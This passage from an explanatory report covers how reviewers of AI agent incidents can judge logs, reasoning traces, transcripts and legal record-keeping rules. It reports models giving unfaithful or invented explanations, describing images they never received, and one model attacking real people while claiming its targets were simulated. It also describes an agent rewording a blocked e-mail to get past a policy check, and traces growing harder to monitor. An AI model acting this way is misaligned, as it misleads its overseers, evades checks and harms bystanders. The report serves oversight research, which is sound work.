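Storing each new piece once takes only 100,000. A developer can get most of the benefit with this smaller amount of storage by saving each piece once and recording which pieces went into each request, in what order and with what cuts. If the developer also saves a checksum of each request, a reviewer can confirm that the rebuilt version is identical to the one the scaffold sent.

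A complete context log shows what the model received, but not whether the model used it. The log also may not include everything the agent did.

### Measuring what a log covers

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of how well a log records an agent's actions. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity is the average share of necessary details recorded for each action that appears.

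Suppose an agent takes ten actions that matter to a review, such as sending messages and deleting files, and the log records eight. To reconstruct an action, a reviewer needs to know the tool, the exact command, the result and the time. Five entries have all four details, and the other three have only the tool's name.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate | 8 ÷ 10 | 0.80 |
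| Record fidelity | (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 8 | 0.72 |
| Share of all necessary details | (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) ÷ 10 | 0.575 |

The last row, which is separate from the two measures, helps readers avoid misreading the fidelity of 0.72. Fidelity leaves out the two missing actions. With those included, the log holds less than three-fifths of what happened, not nearly three-quarters.

Both measures also give every action equal weight, so a log can score well and still lack the one deletion under review. Similarly, if the log never records who approved an action, adding more entries won't show whether the agent had permission.

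Bozoğlan and colleagues tested 39 openly available models and one commercial model on an agent that answers questions about databases. When the software rejected a model's command, the log recorded the reason for the rejection but not the command. For ten days, the researchers could tell that a required item was missing but not where the model had put it instead. Once they captured the commands, they found five defects in the software. One rule required an item for one tool and forbade it for a related tool, and the software then failed the run because the item was missing. Without changing the models, the researchers made five changes to the software that raised six models' scores by 6 to 21 points out of 30.

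The coverage rate has a more basic weakness, because calculating it requires knowing that there were ten actions, and an incomplete log can't supply that number. The measure also catches only missing entries, but a log can contain entries for things that never happened. In the same project, the program that launched batches of tests once reported 48 completed runs within a minute, when it hadn't run any. The researchers discovered this by comparing the program's log with the detailed record that each run writes.

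### Integrity and completeness

Developers often answer doubts about a log by making it tamper-evident. In a hash chain, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. A digital signature shows who vouched for the entries. Both protect integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the stored entries. Neither ensures completeness, meaning that no relevant entry is missing, because an action that was never logged doesn't break the chain or invalidate a signature.

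*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed and hash-chained log passes every check and contains three e-mails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore leaves the sender of the fourth e-mail undecided until another record shows who sent it.

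In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the problem with a real scaffold, the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to its log and then made the scaffold write false logs as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain flagged none of the 28 logs, because the scaffold had sealed the false version from the start. A second log, kept outside the scaffold, flagged all 28.

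Those falsehoods were deliberate, but logs can also have gaps that nobody intended. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found dropped tool calls, from this or a similar cause, in 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with one model. A reviewer reading those logs could not learn what else the model had tried to do. Across five agents, 33 of 365 unaltered logs would have misled a reader, who could not have distinguished them from the sound ones. Nearly all of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

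Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Researchers made small changes to 115 logs and showed the originals and the altered copies to people and to AI models. By majority vote, the people flagged 37 percent of the altered copies and 10 percent of the originals. One AI model flagged 85 percent of the altered copies, but also 42 percent of the originals.

The outside log works because a scaffold has to communicate with the model and act on the computer, and a separate program can record both. Comparing this log with the scaffold's own shows what the scaffold left out or made up. In a test where the researchers fixed their rules in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The test covered only tasks of up to seven minutes. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a log that an outsider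 can check without trusting the framework itself.

In a further experiment of 14 runs, the researchers set the scaffold to tell the model that a failing test had passed and to write the same falsehood in its log. The outside record of the model's input also contained the false result, because that was what the model had received. The record of activity on the computer included the test program's exit code, which showed that the test had failed in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change. A reviewer needs both records to distinguish a model that misread a test result from one that received a false result.

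An outside log also needs a trustworthy operator, since the operator could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues checked their log against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched exactly. Logging need not slow the agent much. Nian and colleagues describe a checkpoint that inspects each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record, which typically adds about eight milliseconds.

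Incomplete logs can still answer some questions. As Zhao points out, one authenticated violation is enough to disprove a claim such as "a person approves every external e-mail", provided the record of approvals is complete. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because the reviewer needs a record that would have shown any violation.

### Estimating the actions that no log recorded

Even if every log is incomplete, a reviewer may be able to estimate how many actions are missing from all of them using capture-recapture, a method that comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the population they marked the first time.

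With logs, each log takes the place of a catch. Suppose a network log contains 80 actions, a list of changes to the agent's files and database contains 60, and 48 actions appear in both. The network log caught 48 of the 60 actions on the other list, or 80 percent. If it caught the same share of all actions, the total is:

80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

The two records together contain 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different actions, so about eight of the estimated 100 are missing from both. This estimate assumes that an action missing from one record is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. If one power failure interrupts both logs, they lose the same actions, so the remaining entries overlap heavily and the logs look more complete than they are.

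Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested when the method works. In the main experiment, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions while the researcher repeatedly shut down and restarted the components that carried the logs. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average 6.8 percent reached no log. The estimate combined the ordinary logs with the end state, meaning what had changed in the system and what had been sent out by the end of the run. It came with a 95 percent interval, a range meant to contain the true count 95 percent of the time.

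The interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, and half the estimates were within about four actions of the truth. But Theodoro had planned 300 runs and excluded 23 because of technical faults, many of which seem to have happened because the laptop running the test went to sleep or ran low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls to just under 90 percent, and the study can't show that the method met its 90 percent target.

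Theodoro lists six conditions for relying on such an estimate. The results below come from that experiment and from earlier ones with simulated losses:

| Condition | Result when it did not hold |
|---|---|
| No trustworthy counter already numbers every action | The estimate is unnecessary, because the counter gives the total |
| Entries for the same action can be matched exactly | Matching by what an action did gave a correct interval only 40 percent of the time in one setting |
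| At least two logs itemize every route an action can take, and no log loses a whole batch at once | 76 percent when a batch tool hid individual actions, and 47 percent when logs lost batches together |
| One of the records is of a different kind, such as the end state | 10 of 277 runs with the two ordinary logs alone |
| Actions that the logs lose together are as likely as others to appear in that record | 19 percent in one simulation |
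| The interval allows for losses that come in blocks | About 56 percent, against 95 percent after widening the interval |

A failed condition doesn't show up in the estimate, and the interval can look just as narrow as it would if the condition held. A reviewer therefore has to check how the logging system works before trusting the estimate.

The method may suit a fleet of agents better than a single incident. Each of Theodoro's runs combined 24 sessions that started at different times, which spread the losses over different parts of the sessions, and a single session has no such averaging. Nobody in the main experiment tried to hide anything, whereas an agent or operator who deletes log entries could choose the ones that matter. Even with a perfect estimate that eight actions are missing, an investigator can't tell whether one of them was the deletion under review.

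### Speech transcripts and the audio behind them

Transcripts of speech need similar caution when a machine has written them. Developers usually report the accuracy of speech recognition as a word error rate:

Word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

Word error rate counts every word equally. Suppose an operator says "do not delete the backup" in a 1,000-word call, and the software's only mistake is to write "do now delete the backup." The error rate is just 0.1 percent, but the transcript reverses the most important instruction in the call.

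Speech recognition software can also invent whole passages, especially during silence or noise, because developers train it to produce likely text. An invented sentence can be as fluent as the real ones around it, so a reader can't identify it from the transcript alone. The reviewer has to keep the original audio and listen to every passage that a finding depends on.

If the listener was an AI agent, the audio alone doesn't establish what the model received. Some voice agents convert speech to text and pass only the text to the model. If the operator in the example was speaking to such an agent, the audio proves that they gave the right order, and the original transcript proves that the model received the wrong one. A reviewer who later transcribes the audio with better software will get a correct transcript that the model never had. Other voice models process audio directly, and any transcript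 is a by-product that played no part in the decision. The reviewer should find out which design the agent used before treating the transcript as its input.

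## Reasoning traces as evidence of what a model noticed

Reviewers often read a model's reasoning trace to find out whether the model noticed a warning in its context. Suppose the database warning had reached the agent. If the agent wrote "the billing system still uses this table", it evidently noticed the warning. If the trace never mentions billing, a reviewer may conclude too quickly that the agent overlooked the warning.

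The second inference is much weaker than the first. Both also depend on whether the cue, meaning the piece of information in question, was in the model's context at that step:

| | Cue in the context | Cue not in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions it | Good evidence that the model recognized the cue, but weak evidence that the cue decided the action | The model guessed it, knew it from training or made it up |
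| Trace doesn't mention it | Weak evidence that the model overlooked it | The model could not have noticed it |

A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the model's output. Researchers usually measure faithfulness by planting a cue whose effect they can check.

### Hints that change the answer but not the explanation

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this research to 2023, when Turpin and colleagues added biasing cues to test questions, such as an answer that a supposed expert favored. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or corrupted them that year, and the models often still gave the same answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet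 acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

Young extended the experiment to 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. For each question, all six hints pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the suggested answer.

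The five text hints changed the answer 10,276 times. A judge model found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models. The rate was only 35.5 percent for the earlier conversation and 79.4 percent for a hint presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key. Since the traces left out about three in ten of the hints that had apparently changed the answer, a trace that doesn't mention a cue is poor evidence that the model missed it.

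These rates depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. The judge model decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method accepted any trace with a telltale phrase, such as one saying what the professor believed, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of judge models. That method gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent and raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 percent. The models apparently mentioned the professor in most cases but often didn't give the professor's opinion as their reason. A reviewer can use the looser standard to check whether a model noticed something but needs the stricter one to learn why it acted.

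Young found a faithfulness rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the judge used a broader definition, and that the model itself may have changed. A reviewer therefore can't apply a published faithfulness rate to an incident. Young also ran each question only once per condition, so some answers may have switched by chance. If so, those answers had no influence to acknowledge, and the models were more faithful than they look.

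Reviewers should also avoid substituting the model's final reply for its trace. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the replies. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its traces and none of its replies.

### Completeness and necessity

According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026), a reasoning trace is faithful only if information flows from the prompt into the trace and from the trace to the answer. When a trace is unfaithful, some information goes from the prompt to the answer without passing through the trace.

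A trace is complete if someone who has read it learns nothing more about the answer by also reading the prompt. In symbols, with P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer:

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

The left side measures how much the prompt reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already knows the trace. Suppose a model writes nearly the same trace with and without a hint, but answers B without it and C with it. A reader can tell which answer followed only by seeing the prompt as well as the trace, so the trace is incomplete.

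A trace is necessary if changing it would change the answer. If the model gives the same answer after someone rewrites its reasoning, the trace may be a justification that played no part in the decision. Establishing necessity requires an experiment, because reading the trace is not enough. Jia and colleagues add a third condition, sufficiency, meaning the trace contains enough information to predict the answer.

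A trace can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a model may need to write out its arithmetic to reach a result, while the trace omits the hint that made it choose one method over another.

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the reasoning traces of three open models and found that this changed the models' answers. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models almost always named Einstein. The researchers then inserted reasoning that the model must avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. Across 50 questions of this kind, the share of answers that included the expected item fell from over 99 percent to between 8 and 26 percent, depending on the model.

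The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models gave the inserted reason in only 1 to 18 percent of cases and otherwise invented respectable ones, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. They disclosed milder inserted reasons in 14 to 71 percent of cases. The test is somewhat artificial because the reasons weren't the models' own, and the researchers counted disclosures strictly. The results are still a good reason not to rely on interviewing a model after an incident. The scaffold may also have dropped the earlier trace from the context by then, leaving the model able only to guess at its reasons.

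Jia and colleagues also looked for ways to score faithfulness without planting hints. One score measured how much the model's answer probabilities shifted when the model couldn't use its trace. It rated a model that had acknowledged 54.3 percent of the hints that changed its answers as more faithful than one that had acknowledged 89.4 percent. Other scores ranked the two models correctly, but the best of them require access to the model's internals, which outside reviewers of a commercial product seldom have.

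### Descriptions of images that never arrived

A model can also describe a cue that it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave models questions about images in 20 categories, including medicine and science, but withheld the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average, when they should have said that the image was missing. When the researchers added instructions common in such tests, most models described such details 90 to 100 percent of the time.

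The invented details included license plate numbers, expiration dates and brain nodules. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. It named diseases, including heart attacks and skin cancer, more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis.

The descriptions in these traces were not noticeably different from those that models write when they have an image. Correct answers don't prove that a model had an image either. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy without images. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test. On new questions from the same test, it scored more than 10 percent higher than radiologists on average, apparently by using patterns in the wording.

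These models date from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. But any agent's upload can fail. Suppose an agent's screenshot never reaches the model, and the model writes "the window shows that the backup has finished". A reviewer who finds the screenshot on disk, showing a backup at 40 percent, will think the model misread it. The reviewer has to confirm that the request included an image before asking how well the model read it.

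Even if the image did arrive, the model may have answered from the wording of the question. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) compare answers with and without the image, because the output alone can't settle this. If the model gives the same answer in similar words both times, they treat it as probably not based on the image. If it confidently describes an image both times but gives different answers, they call the case ambiguous, because adding an image might just have triggered a different guess.

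Showing the model a wrong image can help with such cases. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) paired each question with the right image, a black one, a different image of the same kind and an unrelated one. A different image of the same kind is the hardest to catch, and it resembles an old screenshot sent to an agent. Before further training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45 to 88 percent of the questions with black or wrong images. Training them to decline cut this to between 3 and 18 percent. But in four training runs, one model then wrongly rejected 3.5 to 25 percent of valid images. So even a model's statement that it can't see an image needs to be checked against the request.

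### When the model had already settled

A model usually states its conclusion at the end of its trace, so readers assume that it reached the conclusion there. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine open models and seven sets of reasoning problems. They divided each trace into steps and applied the logit lens at each one, which converts a model's internal state into probabilities for possible next words. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, then checked whether the written text had reached that answer yet.

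The internal signal and the text agreed on an average of 61.9 percent of steps. In 58 percent of the detected mismatches, the internal signal had already stabilized while the model went on writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers, which suggests that the answers didn't depend on that text.

Agreement varied by task, from 91 percent for one model on logic problems to 4 percent for another on planning problems. The method also tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it would miss cases where a model settled early on a wrong one, which are often the cases a reviewer cares about after an incident.

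A reviewer without access to a model's internals may still be able to stop the model partway through its trace and make it answer immediately. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) calls this forced answering. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) describes repeating it after each step to find where the model settled on its final answer.

Suppose an agent's trace has 30 steps and first mentions a warning in step 20. A reviewer cuts the trace after step 5 and asks for a decision 50 times, and the agent chooses to delete a table in 48 of the runs. When the reviewer repeats the test with the trace cut after step 20, the agent again chooses deletion in 48 of 50 runs. These results would suggest that the agent had settled on deletion long before it wrote about the warning. The mention in step 20 would still be good evidence that the agent recognized the warning, but not that the warning ever had a chance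 to change the decision. However, forcing an early answer is artificial, since an agent that leans toward deletion at step 5 might have chosen differently if allowed to continue.

The position of a cue in the trace is also a poor guide to when the model first registered it. The model has the whole context before it writes its first word, so it may have used the cue from the start and mentioned it only later.

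### When traces are better evidence

Traces are more informative when the model can't do the task without them. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) explains why such tasks exist. A model does a limited number of computing steps for each piece of text it writes, but some problems need a long series of dependent steps whose length isn't known in advance. The model can work through them by writing down intermediate results, reading them back and continuing from there. If it needs those results to reach the answer, they are part of how it got there.

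Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much individual reasoning steps matter. They had small models solve math problems, restarted them 50 times from each step, and counted how often they reached the original answer. Nearly every solution to hard competition problems contained at least one step that clearly changed that rate, while fewer solutions to easier problems did.

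The important steps were hard to recognize by reading. In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark made no difference, but the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised the chance that the model would reach its final answer from about 52 to 94 percent. AI judges were somewhat better than a simple baseline at finding the important steps, but they missed many. A human reviewer looking for the sentence that "explains" an incident could also easily pick the wrong one, especially if they already know how the incident ended.

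Even when a model needs a reasoning trace, the trace may not show timing accurately. Li and colleagues found that written reasoning tended to help most where the text and the internal signal agreed least.

These results suggest that a trace is better evidence of a long plan than of whether a model noticed a single cue. An agent that works out a ten-step route around a security control probably has to write some of it down. Noticing a one-line warning takes very little computation, so a model can notice the warning and act on it without writing anything.

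Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that developers should invest in monitoring reasoning traces because they can reveal an intent to misbehave, but warned that this opportunity may be fragile. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. OpenAI also found that later training can give models more control over what they write in their traces, and it expects traces to become less useful for monitoring.

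### Rerunning the step with the cue removed

If reading the trace can't settle whether a cue mattered, the reviewer can test it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames an agent's failure on something in its history should have such a test behind the claim. A person who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. A basic version has five steps:

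1. Restore the context exactly as it was before the model began writing the trace for that step.
2. Run the model on it many times without changes, and count how often it takes the action under review.
3. Remove the cue wherever it appears, including in the agent's own earlier notes, and put neutral text of similar length in its place. Run the model the same number of times.
4. Restore the cue but alter it so that it points the other way, and run the model again.
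5. Compare the rates.

A test of a single decision is easier to interpret than a rerun of the whole task. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) explains that later steps in a rerun may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested.

Suppose that the database agent deleted the table "orders_2024" and wrote in its trace that it chose the table for its size. The context also included the date when someone last opened the table, 14 months earlier, and the billing warning. The trace mentions neither. The counts below are invented:

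| Context for the deletion step | Runs in which the agent deletes the table |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 45 of 50 |
| Date removed | 10 of 50 |
| Date changed to the previous day | 4 of 50 |
| Billing warning removed | 47 of 50 |

The date strongly influenced the decision, even though the agent never mentioned it. Removing the date cut the deletion rate from 90 to 20 percent, a drop of 70 percentage points with a 95 percent margin of error of about 14 points. Changing the date had a similar effect, so the agent was responding to the date's content and not just to an extra line of text.

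The result doesn't prove that the date caused the deletion under review, because the agent sometimes deletes the table without it. In 100 runs with the date, the agent would delete the table about 90 times, and at most 20 of those deletions would have happened anyway. So the date would make the difference in at least 70 of the 90, or about 78 percent. The test also doesn't show that the agent was wrong about the table's size, which may have mattered too. The reviewer would have to change the size separately to find out whether it did.

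Removing the warning made no clear difference, but with only 50 runs of each version, the warning could still have lowered the deletion rate by up to about 15 points. Even if it had no effect, the agent may have recognized the warning and dismissed it, like a driver who sees a school bus's stop arms and keeps going. The reviewer can look for this in the traces from the runs that kept the warning. If the model calls the warning outdated in several of them, it was able to recognize the warning in that context, though it may not have done so in the original run.

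The reviewer could also ask the model which tables have warnings. A correct answer shows that the information was available and readable, but the question alerts the model to look for warnings, and the agent in the incident had no such prompt.

### A stated belief put to the test

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced this problem in an incident in July 2026. During a test of its hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports on simulated replications of the test. In these, as in the incident, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid.

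The researchers found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The model could recognize the harm, at least when a question drew its attention to it. This makes it doubtful that the model attacked because it sincerely misjudged the situation, as its stated belief implied. But the model may still have missed the harm while it was working, just as a driver can miss something they would spot if asked to look.

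A weakness of simulated reruns is that the targets really are simulated, so a model that concludes this is right even if its reasons are bad. The researchers could still check whether those reasons were valid. They recommend treating harmful behavior in tests as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

### Limits of the rerun test

A model's output is partly random, so a single rerun with a different result means very little. A reviewer who tests 20 irrelevant cues should expect about one to look significant at the usual 5 percent level. Reviewers should therefore choose the cues and the number of runs in advance, and repeat any test that gives a surprising result.

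To follow an agent beyond one decision, a reviewer must restore its surroundings as well as its context, and errors in the restoration can go unnoticed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. The experiment involved no language model, so it doesn't measure how often such errors change an agent's behavior. It does show that a reviewer should compare unedited reruns with the original run as well as with each other.

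An edit can also create a situation that could never have occurred. If an agent corrupted a file at step 10 and the reviewer deletes all mention of this from the context, the agent at step 15 faces a damaged file with no record of how it was damaged. Its reaction may have little to do with the incident.

The reviewer also needs the full context, which many logs don't contain. If the agent deletes the table in only 3 of 50 unchanged reruns, part of the context may be missing. The model may also have changed, or the original deletion may have been a rare event.

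Companies also retire and replace models, so a reviewer who may need the test should run it soon after the incident or ask the provider to maintain access to the version involved.

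## Evidence standards for AI incident reviews

A reviewer can rerun a model or test a video only if someone kept the right records, and companies usually decide what to keep long before an incident. Laws determine part of what they keep, but as of December 2026 they do much more to preserve records of what a car or an AI system did than of the inputs it received.

### What current rules require

The US rule on event data recorders covers a car's motion and the driver's use of the controls. Even the longer recordings required from September 2028 won't have to include the camera or radar data that a driving system received.

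NHTSA also has a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or the more advanced driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot. The current version took effect on June 16, 2025, according to NHTSA. Reportable crashes include any that kill someone or send someone to the hospital. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA says it shortened the reporting form by removing items that weren't critical to safety. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information. That exception could preserve a second account, but a company may not know that its information differs until it has seen the other report.

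In its recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona and the association of state vehicle administrators after the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) asked for safety plans from companies that test self-driving cars and for expert review of those plans, but not for better recording. By contrast, French investigators asked for more complete flight recorders after the Air France crash.

UN Regulation 157, which many countries outside the United States apply, requires cars with automated lane-keeping systems to record when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency maneuver or detects a collision. These entries help establish whether the driver or the software was in control. The regulation does not require the car to save the camera images or the list of objects the software detected.

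Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will require systems it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. But the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act doesn't specify what data to record. A company could arguably log every decision its hiring software makes and leave out the applications.

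Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. These systems must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, who verified the results, and any input that led to a match. Suppose police search station cameras for a missing child, and the software fails to recognize her. The minimum log would show that the software was running but wouldn't have to include her picture, because there was no match. A reviewer could use such a log to investigate a false match, but not to find out why the software missed the child.

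The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act leaves cars and aircraft almost entirely to their own safety laws. Unless those laws adopt similar rules, a robotaxi company won't have to keep Article 12 logs even after 2028.

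Once the duties apply, companies that provide high-risk systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Six months may be too short for some attacks on AI agents. An attacker might plant false notes in an agent's memory a few at a time, and the earliest logs could be gone before anyone notices. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which gathers 23 experts' views on how to report such incidents.

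Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident involving a high-risk system within 15 days of learning about it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

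Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027. This delay and the exemption for existing systems suggest that few companies, if any, have to report yet, though the law doesn't say so directly. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a company would not have to report a security flaw like the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot unless it led to the kinds of harm listed in the Act.

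The Act also called for official guidance on these reports by August 2025. The European Commission issued a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, its reports usually go to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for AI. The AI Office can order the company to explain the system, give access to it and retain any data needed to check compliance. A retention order can stop automatic deletion, but it can't recover data the company has already deleted.

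Technical standards may eventually supply the missing detail. According to Zhao, an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft stage in August 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in September. Zhao could not read either text, and a reviewer shouldn't assume that they will require companies to keep inputs. Zhao did examine a draft on agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The draft requires tamper-evident records, but its minimum fields include only the action that an agent requested, without the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an e-mail.

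Guidance on forensic video covers recordings that already exist. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, a US group of practitioners, advises examiners to preserve the original and document their processing so that others can repeat it. Courts then decide whether the method is sound enough for a jury. Some state courts apply the *Frye* test of general acceptance, as in *Puloka*. Federal courts apply the *Daubert* test, which also considers testing, peer review and error rates. A video can pass either test and still show less than a driver could have seen. For instance, a judge might admit it to prove where a car was without deciding whether it accurately represents visibility.

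| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Record of what the driver or system was given | Record of what the driver or system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| US event data recorder rule | In force, with longer recordings from September 2028 | None | Speed, braking and throttle |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | In force | Only what the company describes | The crash and its circumstances, on a form |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force where countries apply it | None | Changes of control, takeover requests and emergency maneuvers |
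| EU AI Act, logging | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Unspecified, except for biometric matches | Events relevant to risk and monitoring |
| EU AI Act, incident reports | Formally applies since August 2026 | Unspecified | The incident, its likely link to the system and any corrective action |
| ISO and European logging standards | Not yet final in September | Unsettled | Unsettled |

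### Three proposals for incidents involving agents

Researchers have proposed fuller records for AI agents than any of these rules require. Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case an investigator asks:

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | A redacted version, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and identifiers |
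| The system | Exact versions, settings and links to public documents | Details of training and design, a history of changes, and secure access to the system itself |
| Tools | Each tool's version, what it let the agent do and what information it could reach | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

Reviewers can easily overlook the state of a tool. Suppose a shopping agent buys two kettles when the user wanted one. The agent may have added a kettle twice, or one may already have been in the cart. To tell whether the agent failed to notice the first kettle, reviewers need to know what the cart contained and what information the agent received about it, as well as what commands the agent issued.

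Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to report an incident as a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of steps that led to it. Nian and colleagues give an invented example of why the sequence matters. An agent tries to send an e-mail, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final e-mail, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

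The trajectory would also include everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, its messages to other agents, and which person or agent gave it each task. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish how much independence designers meant an agent to have from how much it had during the incident. They also want the full context stored in tamper-proof form, because an attacker's text may appear there only briefly.

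Low-level logs can be hard to interpret even when they are complete. A log might record where on the screen an agent clicked, but a reviewer wants to know that it clicked "approve". To judge what the agent noticed, the reviewer also needs the screenshot the model received. Pustozerova and colleagues leave open how to translate low-level records into meaningful actions, which items should be mandatory, and how long before and after an incident the log should run. Their proposed list is preliminary, and nobody has tested it on a set of real incidents.

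Zhao proposes a way to determine which conclusions the records can support. Before anyone reads the records, the reviewer has to specify the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed, who writes them, and a rule for deciding whether they support the claim, contradict it, or can't settle it.

A claim that an agent sent no unapproved e-mail needs support from a record the agent doesn't write, such as a mail gateway's log. The agent's own log would look the same if it had sent one and left it out. The argument is sound, but it assumes the gateway records accurately and no message can bypass it. Zhao has not tested the method on real or simulated audits.

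A single authentic request to the model that contains the warning disproves the claim that the warning never reached the model. To support that claim, a reviewer needs every request from the relevant period and evidence that none is missing.

These proposals mainly cover logs and don't explain how to judge a video or a human observer, so reviewers also have to draw on crash investigation and vision research.

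### A checklist for claims about perception

1. State the claim in a form that someone can test. Name the observer, the thing they supposedly could have noticed, the latest moment when noticing it would have helped, and the evidence that would prove the claim wrong. Otherwise people can argue that something was noticeable and offer only proof that it was there. Dubois and colleagues give similar advice for research on logs. They turn "Why did the agent fail on a coding challenge?" into a narrower question, such as whether missing tools caused the failure, and then search for errors like "command not found".
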